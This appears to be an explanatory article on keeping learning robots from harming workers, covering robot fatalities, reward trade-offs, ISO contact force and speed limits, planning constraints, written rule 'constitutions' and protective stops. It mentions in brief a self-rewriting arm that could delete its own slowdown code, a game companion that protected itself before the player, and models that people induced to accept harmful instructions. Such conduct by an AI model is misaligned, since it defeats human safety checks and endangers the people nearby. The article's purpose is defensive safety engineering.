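# Preventing learning robots from harming people: presence sensing, safety limits and control of self-modification

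## Why learning makes a robot harder to keep safe

A conventional industrial robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed. To protect people from it, safety engineers list the ways the finished machine could hurt someone, add guards and stops, test the result and approve it. This procedure is less reliable for a learning robot, which acquires some of its behaviour from data or practice and may develop a dangerous motion after the test.

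A robot arm at a factory bench might pick up metal parts and hand them to a worker, who fits them into a housing. Its sensors, such as a camera above the bench and encoders that read the angle of each joint, measure the arm and its surroundings. Many times a second, a computer follows a rule called the policy to turn those measurements into commands for the motors. An engineer can write a policy by hand, but a learning robot gets one in other ways. In learning from demonstration, for instance, a person performs the task and an algorithm works out a policy from the recordings.

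In reinforcement learning, the arm tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, such as one point for each part that reaches the worker's hand. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. This procedure does not protect the worker unless someone builds protection in, either through the reward or outside the learning process.

### From fences to shared workspaces

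Early industrial robots mostly worked apart from people. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) writes that the first robot in a car plant pulled parts from a die-casting machine in 1961, and describes traditional industrial robots as working mainly in cages or cells.

Keeping people and robots apart failed when people had a reason to enter the robots' area. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack where robotic vehicles fetched parts, and one vehicle's arm struck and killed him. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals later wrote that Williams had entered to investigate a malfunction; other accounts say he was fetching parts by hand because the robot was too slow. The machine kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found him. According to the Computer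 History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million. Layne counts the death as the first in the United States to involve a robot.

Some robots were already fenced off before deaths like Kenji Urada's. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how Urada died in 1981 at a Japanese plant where unhooking the fence cut the robot's power. He climbed over the fence instead, and his colleagues did not know that opening it would stop the arm.

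A similar death in the United States in 1984 prompted an alert from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that studies workplace injury. According to NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), the safety rail had a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. The operator had apparently gone over, through or around the rail instead, without triggering the interlock, and the robot's back end pinned him against a steel pole. NIOSH therefore recommended a backup that detects the person directly, using motion sensors, floor sensors, or light curtains, which stop the machine when a body breaks a beam.

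Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. Maintenance appears in 24 of the records. The deaths are good evidence that people still enter robot cells, but most appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, so they provide little evidence about robots that learn.

The arm at the bench cannot stay in a fenced cell, since its job is to reach towards a person. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) explain in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that when a robot is fenced off, engineers only have to show that the isolation works, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. In a shared workspace, engineers must examine the robot, the tools, the layout and the task, and set values such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from the worker.

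That examination is based on the assumptions that the hardware, software, workplace and task are finished before anyone uses the robot, and that experts can foresee every hazardous condition. Eder and colleagues judged that neither assumption fits a robot that learns new tasks on the job. Each newly learned task needs its own safety assessment, as does the learning process.

Layne still recommends guarded cells for traditional robots, with a complete power shutdown during non-routine work. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how robot safety concerns have accumulated. Engineers first dealt with failing components, then with the force of contact between robots and people, and now also with harmful decisions by machines whose components all work as designed. The arm at the bench needs safeguards against all three. A learned policy mainly adds to the risk of harmful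 decisions, for which standards are least settled.

### Three kinds of learning machine

How far a test result can be trusted depends on what may change after the test.

Engineers finish training a frozen arm's policy before they install it near a worker. Their tests remain evidence about the installed policy, although they cannot cover situations that nobody tried. If the manufacturer later sends out a newly trained policy, the old tests apply to the policy it replaced.

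An adapting arm keeps changing its policy as it works, while its reward and learning algorithm stay as its engineers set them. It might shift its hand-over point for a shorter worker or alter its grip for a new part. For such systems, Eder and colleagues discuss a proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby to finish certification while the machine runs. Engineers write the safety requirements in a form that a computer can check, then derive a monitor from those requirements to block any behaviour that violates them. This is easier than testing the arm beforehand, because the monitor needs to check only the arm's current behaviour, not every behaviour it could adopt.

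A self-rewriting arm can also change its program. It might write and store new control code, redefine what earns reward or replace its own learning method. If the code that slows the arm near the worker sits in the same program as the code that plans hand-overs, a rewrite that makes hand-overs quicker could remove the slowdown because it adds time. Some parts of an adapting arm's program never change, so an engineer can use them to show that certain things hold for every policy the arm might learn. A self-rewriting arm may have no such parts unless someone has put them where the arm cannot write.

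Self-modification here means any lasting change that a system makes to its own policy, code, memory, objective or learning method. It includes the adapting arm's small adjustments as well as the rewriting of programs.

### Four ways to lose a tested prohibition

Even if engineers have trained the arm not to strike the worker, and it has passed every test of that training, it can still strike the worker. Each kind of failure calls for a different remedy.

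Exploration is the most direct reason that learning makes a robot harder to keep safe. A reinforcement learner finds out which actions bring reward by trying them, and Eder and colleagues stress that this means performing undesirable actions as well as desirable ones. A robot arm that tries swinging its elbow faster has no data yet on what happens when the swing hits a person's hand. Training in simulation avoids this risk, as long as the simulation is good enough. However, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, predicted a shift towards training in the real world because complexities such as human behaviour are hard to simulate.

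The reward for doing a task can also outweigh the penalty for collisions, which designers often set by subtracting points for each one. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, the announcement of a set of test environments for safe exploration, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

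The same arithmetic applies at the bench. With invented numbers, let a careful motion deliver 100 parts an hour without striking anyone, and a fast motion deliver 120 with one strike an hour. At one point per part and a fine of 15 points per strike, the careful motion earns 100 points and the fast one 105, so learning settles on the fast one. In general the fast motion wins whenever

*G* > *p* × *F*,

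where *G* is the extra reward per hour, *p* the number of strikes per hour and *F* the fine. A fine above 20 would reverse the result here. But if the fast motion struck the worker only once in ten hours, the fine would have to exceed 200, so the rarer the injury, the larger the fine that prevents it, and the designer seldom knows *p* in advance. A very large fine has a drawback too, since an arm that barely moves may then score best.

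OpenAI's alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and raise the collision penalty, *F*, during training until the learner meets that rate, so nobody has to guess the right value of *F*. Someone must still decide how often the robot may hit a worker, and collisions can still occur while the penalty is rising.

Even a frozen policy can go wrong if conditions at work differ from those in training. An arm that learned from workers who reach with the right hand may meet one who reaches with the left, or one who is tired and slow to withdraw. Eder and colleagues reviewed a scheme for training robots with a simulated human partner and found that, as it stood, it would need a new human model and a new round of learning for each person. They also cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from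 the demonstrator's because its hand and grip were different. A safety assessment of the demonstration would therefore not have covered the motion the robot learned.

Later learning can erase earlier behaviour, a problem machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most learned policies today are neural networks, which use the same large set of numbers to produce every behaviour. Suppose the adapting arm practises with a heavier part for a month, and nobody stands on its left in that time. The adjustments that improve its handling of the part may also change how it responds to a person on its left, and no example would correct that change. The change would go unnoticed until someone stepped into that spot, and a test of the new skill alone would miss it.

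### Hard and soft constraints

Engineers can limit the arm with hard or soft constraints. A hard constraint applies no matter how much breaking it would improve task performance, and learning cannot change it. A soft constraint is a penalty or budget, such as a penalty for collisions, that the learner weighs against task reward.

*Safe Learning in Robotics (2021)*, a review of learning methods for robot control, places a probabilistic level between the two. Let *v* be the speed of the arm when the worker is within reach, and *v*max the highest speed allowed there:

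- Hard: *v* ≤ *v*max at every moment.
- Probabilistic: *v* ≤ *v*max with at least some stated probability, such as 99%.
- Soft: the learner maximises reward minus λ × (the excess of *v* over *v*max), where the number λ sets how much the excess costs.

Real systems often mix the levels. According to the review, limits on what the motors may do are typically hard, while limits on where the robot may be are sometimes soft.

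*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning (2022)* reports that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses soft constraints. These let the robot learn about safety from experience, so nobody has to supply a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, but the robot may explore any action, safe or not. Hard constraints rule out unsafe actions but require such a model. To enforce a speed limit near a moving hand, for example, engineers must know how quickly the arm can brake and how quickly the hand can arrive. If they allow for the worst case, the arm will often move more slowly than it needed to.

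*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions (2025)* reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic and accepts soft ones in simulation, or where the system can recover from a small overshoot. It recommends combining them, with penalties during training and a hard filter on commands once the robot is running. That seems right for the arm at the bench, because a blow to the worker's head would be catastrophic and no number of delivered parts should offset it.

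The second half of the definition, that learning cannot change the limit, matters most for the self-rewriting arm, because even a mathematically absolute speed limit may be stored in a file that the arm can edit.

### Positive control and the hold-to-run switch

A limit also needs a way to stop the machine, and that can fail too. A hold-to-run switch lets a machine move only while someone presses it. The machine stops when the operator lets go, and also if the operator faints or the cable breaks, provided the designer has made "no signal" mean "no motion". An ordinary stop button can instead be designed to stop the machine only when a signal gets through. A broken cable then disables the button without anyone noticing.

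Positive control here means a safeguard that permits dangerous motion only while a required signal is present. Safety engineers use the phrase in different ways. In air traffic control, it means that controllers keep all the aircraft in a region apart. Machine builders use the term "positive opening" when a moving guard forces a switch's contacts apart instead of relying on a spring to do so. A specification that requires "positive control" should therefore state which signal permits motion and how soon the machine stops once that signal is lost.

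The worker at the bench needs both hands for the parts and cannot hold a button, so the signal has to come from equipment that repeatedly confirms that no one is in danger. The learned policy must not be able to produce that signal itself. Stopping the arm when the signal ends is a safety function, meaning that its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. This is a protective stop, which happens automatically, unlike an emergency stop, which a person presses. The protective stop should bring the arm to a safe state, the condition engineers have chosen for when something goes wrong. For an arm bolted to a bench, this can simply mean standing still with the brakes on.

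### The order of the work

Engineers must first state what the robot must not do, far more exactly than Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do. They then have to detect people and stop the robot in time, which is harder if the robot falls over when it loses power. While the robot is learning, they must also limit the harm its experiments can do. They can place a safety filter between the policy and the motors to pass, alter or replace each command so that the robot stays within its limits.

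If a robot can rewrite itself, it must not be able to change its safety limits. Each proposed change should also have to pass an update gate, a set of checks made before the robot uses the change. Some of these checks cover the protected set, the safety-critical behaviours that no update may make worse. Later sections cover law and technical standards, and then how much all these measures can secure.

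## Stating what the robot must not do to people

No sensor measures harm, so an engineer cannot test a robot against the instruction "do not harm people" until someone restates it in terms a machine can check. Engineers and computer scientists have tried physical limits on speed and force, logical conditions that a plan may not break, and written rules that a learned model interprets. Physical limits are the easiest to verify, but they cover only harm from contact. Written rules can cover almost any kind of harm, but they are much harder to rely on.

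### Limits on contact

Most physical limits for shared workspaces come from *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, known as ISO/TS 15066. It gives four ways for a person and a robot to work together. The robot can stand still under monitoring while the person is close. The person can guide it by hand. The robot can slow and stop as the person approaches, which requires a separation distance that the next section explains. Or it can keep moving and even touch the person, as long as the force and pressure stay under the limit for the part of the body touched. This last method, called power and force limiting, suits an arm that hands parts to someone.

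The limits come mainly from experiments on pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that German accident insurers had also searched published injury data for reference values. Pain generally starts before injury, so a limit set at the onset of pain leaves some margin. The margin for a child or a frail person is less clear because the volunteers were healthy adults.

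Because the Mainz probe pressed slowly and a moving arm strikes, the specification doubles the permitted force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. The chest limit rises from 140 newtons (N) to 280 N. ISO expected these values to change in later editions. Researchers at Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German institute for applied research, collected better data between 2015 and 2019. They tested over 100 people with a pendulum as well as a probe, and calculated separate limits for impacts and for sustained pressure.

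The limits now also appear in ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the 2025 edition includes them unchanged. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition named the four methods but gave no details on how to carry them out. The new edition explains how to assess a contact and requires the integrator, the firm that combines robot, tools and workplace, to measure the resulting forces and pressures. It also applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, not to robots, so a manufacturer's claim that an arm is safe around people is not enough until someone has examined the gripper, the parts and the bench.

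### From a force to a speed

A controller must limit the robot's speed before any collision, so that the force stays acceptable if one happens. The specification derives this limit from a simple model in which two masses collide with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass, *m*R, is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. The struck part of the body has effective mass *m*H, and the spring, of stiffness *k*, represents the flesh.

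Suppose the arm arrives at speed *v* and the person is standing still. The spring compresses until both masses move at a common speed, *v*\*. Momentum stays the same throughout, so

*m*R *v* = (*m*R + *m*H) *v*\*.

The moving energy at the start is ½ *m*R *v*². At greatest compression it is ½ (*m*R + *m*H) *v*\*². Substituting for *v*\* and subtracting gives the energy that has gone into the flesh:

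½ μ *v*², where μ = *m*R *m*H / (*m*R + *m*H).

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of person and robot. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores energy *F*²/2*k*. If *F* is the highest permitted force, the arm may bring no more energy than that, so ½ μ *v*² = *F*²/2*k*, and the highest permitted speed is

*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*).

The specification derives the same formula by assuming that the collision is fully inelastic, with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

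For a blow to the worker's chest, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values: 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre (25,000 N/m) and a mass of 40 kg. A brief impact doubles the force to 280 N. For the robot, the specification takes half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the gripper carries, so an arm with 24 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper counts as 12 kg. Then

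μ = (12 × 40) / (12 + 40) = 9.23 kg,

*v* = 280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) = 280 / 480 ≈ 0.58 m/s.

Picking up a 2 kg part lowers the limit to about 0.55 m/s. The choice of body part matters far more, as does whether that part can move away. The same formula, applied to the same 12 kg arm with the other values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list, gives these speeds:

| Contact | Permitted force | Stiffness | Body mass | Permitted speed |
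|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 25,000 N/m | cannot recoil | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 75,000 N/m | cannot recoil | 0.15 m/s |
| Face, free to move | 65 N | 75,000 N/m | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The rows for trapped contact follow a correction by Zanella and colleagues. A hand caught between the gripper and the metal housing cannot recoil, so all the arm's kinetic energy goes into the flesh, and μ should equal the robot's full effective mass. The specification lowers the permitted force for such contacts but keeps the body's ordinary mass in the formula. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the danger, especially for the neck, arms and hands. The risk to hands matters here because the worker's hands are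 near the robot arm all day.

They also question the rule that estimates the mass a person feels in a collision as half the robot's moving mass. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. In many postures the estimate is too high, which slows the robot more than necessary, but in some it is too low, so the calculated speed limit is too high. Calculating the true value continuously requires an accurate model of the arm and a reliable prediction of where contact will occur.

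They calculated how much such caution lowers the speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a small research arm. With the mass calculated for each posture and no risk of trapping, the average limit for contact with a hand was 2.2 m/s. With the fixed mass and trapping always assumed possible, it fell to 14% of that. If the robot could not tell which part of the body it might hit, it had to assume the face, and the limit for every movement became 0.10 m/s.

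Designers therefore have a strong incentive to let a camera decide which limit applies. By the table's figures, an arm that mistakes a face for a hand would move at 1.35 m/s where the limit is 0.13 m/s, and the modelled force would be near 660 N against a limit of 65 N. If a learned vision system chooses the limit, the limit is only as reliable as that system. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a scheme with a similar weakness. The controller drives the motors so that the arm yields to a push as if it were lighter, which permits higher speeds. The control settings then become part of the safety case, and a learner that can change them can invalidate the limit. An engineer who wants a hard constraint should accept the slower fixed speed or arrange the bench so that the arm cannot reach a worker's head height.

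Even a correct speed limit does not permit the robot to hit people. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) advises designers to keep contact to a minimum. *Safe physical HRI*, a 2019 study of how to combine speed limits with separation distances, interprets the ISO specification as forbidding any forceful contact with the head. Under that interpretation, the face row in the table would have no practical use.

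### Why a knife defeats the calculation

The chest calculation used a force limit, but the specification also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) applied the pressure limit to a chest impact from an almost identical arm. With a contact area of 1 square centimetre, the limit allowed a force of 240 N and a speed of 0.50 m/s. Below about 1.2 square centimetres, the pressure limit is therefore stricter than the force limit, and the permitted speed falls in proportion to the area.

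If the arm holds a knife whose edge would touch the chest over 5 square millimetres, the permitted force is 12 N and the permitted speed is 25 millimetres per second. For a point of 1 square millimetre, the permitted speed is 5 millimetres per second, which is too slow for all but a few tasks.

Even those speeds would not be safe, because the formula treats flesh as a spring that compresses and recovers, and the limits it uses are for blunt contact. A blade can keep cutting at very low speed if the motors keep pushing. Zanella and colleagues similarly note that the same amount of energy causes sharp pain from a needle but little or none from a foam ball.

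A tool that must be sharp needs a safeguard other than the speed limit. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard lists rounded edges, larger contact areas and soft surfaces among the ways to make contact less harmful, but none of these is possible for such a tool. *Human-robot collaboration*, in the trade magazine Industrial Production, warns that pointed or sharp-edged workpieces may still require a fence.

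Learning makes this harder, because the arm may pick up things that nobody considered when calculating its speed limit, such as a freshly cut metal part with a burr that can cut someone. A speed limit is valid only for a stated set of tools and parts, so a robot that can choose what to grasp also needs a rule about what it may hold.

### Asimov's First Law as a condition on plans

A rule about what the robot may hold or where it may leave things concerns the state of the world and can apply long before the robot touches anyone. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", are the best-known attempt at rules for robots. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Under the Second, it must obey people unless that would break the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

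In the story, the laws fail when a robot sent to fetch fuel from a dangerous place runs in circles because the order and the danger balance each other. It stops only when a man puts himself at risk and the First Law takes priority. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and quote a more basic complaint that roboticists made in 2009, that the laws are in English and nobody knew how to program them.

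In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to translate part of Asimov's laws for planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that turns the present state of the world into the desired one. A person lists the particular conditions that matter, without having to define harm in general, and the planner respects those conditions through two commands.

The command *dont-disturb*(*C*) forbids the agent to make condition *C* false at any point. Let *W*₀ be the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after action *j* of a plan with *n* actions. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every instance of *C*,

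if *C* holds in *W*₀, then *C* holds in *W*ⱼ for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

The command *restore*(*C*) is weaker than *dont-disturb*. The agent may make *C* false along the way but must make it true again by the end, unless the user's goal requires *C* to be false. Weld and Etzioni rank *restore* below the user's goal, because tidiness matters less than doing the job, and *dont-disturb* above it, so the agent must refuse an order it cannot carry out safely.

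Their planning example involves a program with orders to free space on a disk. Its user has imposed *dont-disturb*(*f* is on backup tape, or *f* is still a file), which means that the program may never delete anything without a copy. The planner considers deleting a file named paper.tex. Before adding any action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint, and it finds that this deletion would break the rule if paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible responses:

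- Disavow: keep the action if its effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, since the file exists.
- Confront: if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that the condition is absent. Deletion has no such condition.
- Evade: make another part of the constraint true, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- Refuse: drop the action and look for another way to free space.

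So the program either backs up the file or leaves it alone. Each check takes little computation, with time that grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Scoring every outcome for its harm and benefit would be more expressive, but in the worst case a planner would have to examine every possible plan to find the best one.

The method also applies to the sharp part at the bench. Under the hard constraint *dont-disturb*(*x* is blunt, or the arm is not holding *x*), the arm could cover a blade before picking it up, or refuse the job. This constraint addresses a hazard that the speed limit does not.

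The method is limited by its assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that every action has a predictable effect, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Weld and Etzioni described relaxing these assumptions as an open problem. All of them fail at the bench, where a camera may miss the burr, the part may slip, and the worker moves whenever she likes. A learned policy is harder still to check, because it usually produces motor commands directly, without a list of named actions and effects. Safety conditions of this kind therefore fit best in the software that chooses the arm's next task, where "pick up the blade" is still a single step.

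### Whether allowing harm counts

*Dont-disturb* translates only the first half of Asimov's First Law. It forbids the agent to cause certain changes but does not require it to prevent them. Weld and Etzioni call an agent that stops people from hurting themselves "vigilant". They considered making an agent vigilant by adding a name to each command, so that the agent would also stop a particular person, or everyone, from violating the condition.

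They saw several problems with this. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo their work or tidy up while they were still busy. Users would probably find such an agent extremely annoying. Worst of all, an agent with incomplete information could always look harder for someone in danger, so it might turn down useful work and spend all its time searching.

Leaving inaction out entirely does not work either. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue against the usual engineering response to danger, which is to shut the robot down and stop all its motors. Stopping can injure someone if the robot is performing a vital function, and some dangers require the robot to act. If the arm at the bench has trapped the worker's fingers against the housing, stopping and locking its brakes will keep them trapped. An arm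 holding a heavy casting over her hands must keep holding it, and a two-legged robot may fall on her if it shuts down.

In each of these cases the robot has created the danger or is the only thing preventing the harm. It seems right to treat such harms as caused by the robot and to write specific requirements against them, such as releasing a trapped hand or keeping hold of a raised load. Engineers can test a finite set of requirements like these, but a general duty to rescue has no clear limit, and a bench arm that tried to fulfil one would make large, unplanned movements near people. If a robot's purpose is to protect someone, as with a machine that catches a falling patient, its task specification should include the rescue and set limits on it.

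### Empowerment

Salge and Polani wanted a measure that would lead a robot to act helpfully in situations nobody had planned for, without first having to understand a word like "harm". They proposed empowerment, which measures how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. Formally, it is the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

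*E*(*r*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *r*).

*r* is the present situation, *A* the action or sequence of actions, and *S*′ the sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits the reading reveals about the action, and the maximum is over every way of choosing actions. If the worker can move her hand to eight distinguishable places and always reaches the one she aims for, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot arm that blocks four of the places reduces it to 2 bits, and one that pins her hand reduces it to 0.

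The proposal uses this quantity in three ways, each a rough counterpart to one of Asimov's laws. The robot protects people by keeping *their* empowerment high, stays responsive to them by maximising their actions' influence on what it senses, and preserves itself by maintaining its own empowerment. In one simulation, a laser that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's path. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them past, so a robot that maximises it would move there without a programmed rule about lasers. The person's empowerment is low when the robot is right beside them, because it is in the way.

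The idea handles inaction well, since a person loses options in the same way whether the robot or something else takes them away. But it has serious gaps as a prohibition. A painful blow that leaves the worker free to move may barely reduce her empowerment. The robot must also know where the person is, what she can do and what she can perceive. And it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it misses slower harms.

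A robot that maximises empowerment can also trade a person's safety against its own. In a computer game, a companion character acted on a weighted sum of empowerment measures. When enemies threatened both it and the human player, it saved itself first, let the player take minor damage and then removed the enemies. Salge and Polani defend the choice, since a player may prefer a small wound to losing a companion. They suspect that a robot that looked far enough ahead would need only the person's empowerment, because it would preserve itself to go on helping. Either way, the robot treats empowerment as a quantity to maximise, so it is a soft constraint, and no factory should accept an arm that lets a worker suffer a minor injury in order to save itself.

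The computation needed to calculate empowerment grows steeply with the number of sensor and motor states and with how far ahead the robot looks. With ten possible movements at each step, three steps produce 1,000 sequences of actions and ten steps produce 10 billion, and the robot has to repeat the calculation for each position it might take up next. Salge and Polani list shortcuts, such as sampling some of the sequences, approximating the channel with simpler mathematics or training a neural network to estimate the answer. Sampling works well only where outcomes are predictable, so it is unsuitable for most rooms with people in them. Their evidence that empowerment can protect people came from simple simulations and the game, and they did not present it as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

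### Rules in plain language

Many harms depend on facts that a force limit or a short list of conditions can't capture. Handing someone a bowl of peanuts is harmless unless that person has a nut allergy. A soft toy may go on a shelf but not on a hot stove. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "semantic safety" for such common-sense constraints and note that nobody could list them all. Large models trained on text and images can now read a rule in English and apply it to a scene, which partly answers the roboticists' old objection to Asimov's laws.

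The team built the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well such models judge these situations. For the part that uses images, they started with ordinary frames from videos of robots and people doing chores. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as putting a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new image and, for each context, some instructions with good, neutral or bad consequences. People voted on whether instructions were undesirable. The context can reverse the answer. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table.

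Other parts of the benchmark draw on hospital reports of injuries and on ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The benchmark holds about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for training, with 2,273 for evaluation. It has 1,140 human labels in total. Most of the material is machine-generated and people checked a small part of it, which matters when interpreting the scores.

When Gemini described a dangerous scene, it also wrote a rule that would prevent the danger. The team assembled these rules into what they call constitutions, lists of instructions that a model receives before each question. To test a constitution, they gave it to a model along with a picture, a context and an instruction, and asked whether the instruction broke the rules. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen while the stove was on. Gemini answered that this would break the rules, cited the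 rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement with human judgements, higher than with human-written constitutions or with none. The team also had models revise the rules automatically, which tended to make them more general and raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The team found that a long, detailed constitution held up better when the model was compromised than a short one such as "do what is best for humanity", which depends heavily on the model already being well aligned.

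Written rules can evidently improve a model's judgement, and a safety assessor can read and correct them, which is impossible with the numbers inside a neural network. Still, at 84.3% agreement, the model disagreed with people about once in six judgements. The agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, even though refusing to serve a harmless meal is only a nuisance, while serving nuts to the allergic guest could kill. The scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

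### Why a written rule is not a hard constraint

A higher score would not make a written rule a hard constraint. A controller that caps the arm's speed at 0.15 m/s compares each commanded speed with that limit and lowers any that exceed it, whatever the learned policy commands. A written rule such as "never serve nuts to someone with an allergy" is part of the model's input, along with the picture and the request, and the model's training determines how much the rule affects its answer. An unusual picture or odd phrasing can change that answer, as can further training, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

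People have induced such models, including some in control of commercial robots, to accept harmful instructions.

A written rule is closest to the probabilistic level of the three levels of constraint in the previous section, but it has no stated probability. Engineers grade a safety function by its chance of dangerous failure per hour of operation. They cannot convert a model's agreement score on a set of questions into such a figure, because nobody knows how often the robot will meet each kind of question at work or how many of the model's errors would injure someone.

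Designers can turn some written rules into conditions that ordinary software can check. For example, if a care home records its residents' allergies and labels its food, "no nuts for this resident" can become a *dont-disturb* condition that the software checks before the robot picks up a plate. The check will still fail if the record or the label is wrong, but staff can audit both for errors.

The model's judgement is useful as a veto in cases that nobody has managed to cover with an exact rule. The model may cancel a task or slow the arm, but it should not be allowed to raise a speed limit or waive a condition. A fixed safety filter can enforce these restrictions, so that if the model wrongly approves a hand-over, the arm still cannot exceed its speed limit near the worker.

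## Detecting people and stopping the machine in time

A controller can enforce a speed limit near a worker's hand only if its sensors detect the hand. For a protective stop, the system must detect the worker, determine that the arm must stop, and bring it to rest before she reaches it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call these stages detection, evaluation and reaction in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

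### From a broken beam to a still arm

Suppose a light curtain, a row of parallel infrared beams, guards the side of the bench where people bring in fresh parts. When a hand breaks a beam, the curtain switches off its output signal within 20 milliseconds. A safety controller, separate from the computer that runs the policy, detects this and switches off its own output 30 milliseconds later. The motors lose power, the brakes close, and the arm takes another 250 milliseconds to stop. With these invented figures, the arm stops 0.3 seconds after the hand breaks the beam.

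This is positive control, because the arm can move only while the signals are present. Ding and colleagues built a similar chain around a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot that carried small cubes between two stations on a conveyor. The stop command travelled by radio, and if the link failed, a timer ran out and triggered a command to stand still. After any stop, the controller kept the robot halted until an operator had cleared the area and acknowledged the event by hand. The manual reset matters because someone who walks all the way through a curtain no longer blocks its beams, and an arm that restarted by itself could hit her inside the cell.

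A bench arm can have its power cut immediately, which the standards call Stop Category 0. In Stop Category 1, the motors first bring the machine to a controlled stop and then lose power. A walking robot would fall over in a Category 0 stop, a problem covered in the next section.

The learned policy should not be part of this chain. If the curtain's signal went to the policy, and the policy told the motors to stop, the stop would depend on a neural network that nobody can test on every input and that later training could change. The policy may receive a copy of the signal so that it can plan around the person, provided that the motors lose power whatever it commands. Ding and colleagues kept a similar separation. Their robot also stopped for obstacles that its own laser sensor detected, but they left this function out of the safety case because nobody had established its reliability, self-diagnosis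 or independence.

### What each sensor detects and misses

No single sensor detects every person in every position. The main types differ as follows.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it misses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Anything opaque that breaks a beam | A person already inside, or one who reaches over or around it | Dirt causes needless stops; a shiny surface nearby can reflect light around a hand |
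| Laser scanner | Objects in a flat plane, with their distance | A hand or head above the plane; anyone behind an obstacle | Dust and steam cause needless stops; a knock can tilt the plane |
| Pressure mat | Weight on the floor | Someone who steps over it or leans in from outside | Trolleys and wear damage the contacts |
| Capacitive skin | A conductive body within centimetres of the arm | A fast approach; contact with an uncovered gripper or part | Moisture and nearby metal change the reading |
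| Radar | Reflecting objects, especially moving ones, even through dust | A very still person, in some designs; anyone behind metal | Metal surfaces produce false echoes |
| Camera with learned detector | People, their position and often which body part is nearest | People in poor light, odd postures or partial view | The software can report an empty scene while the camera works perfectly |

Many failures of the simpler devices are easy to notice. A dirty light curtain, for example, stops the arm and halts production until someone cleans the lens. But if a learned detector misses a crouching person, the arm keeps moving with no sign that anything is wrong.

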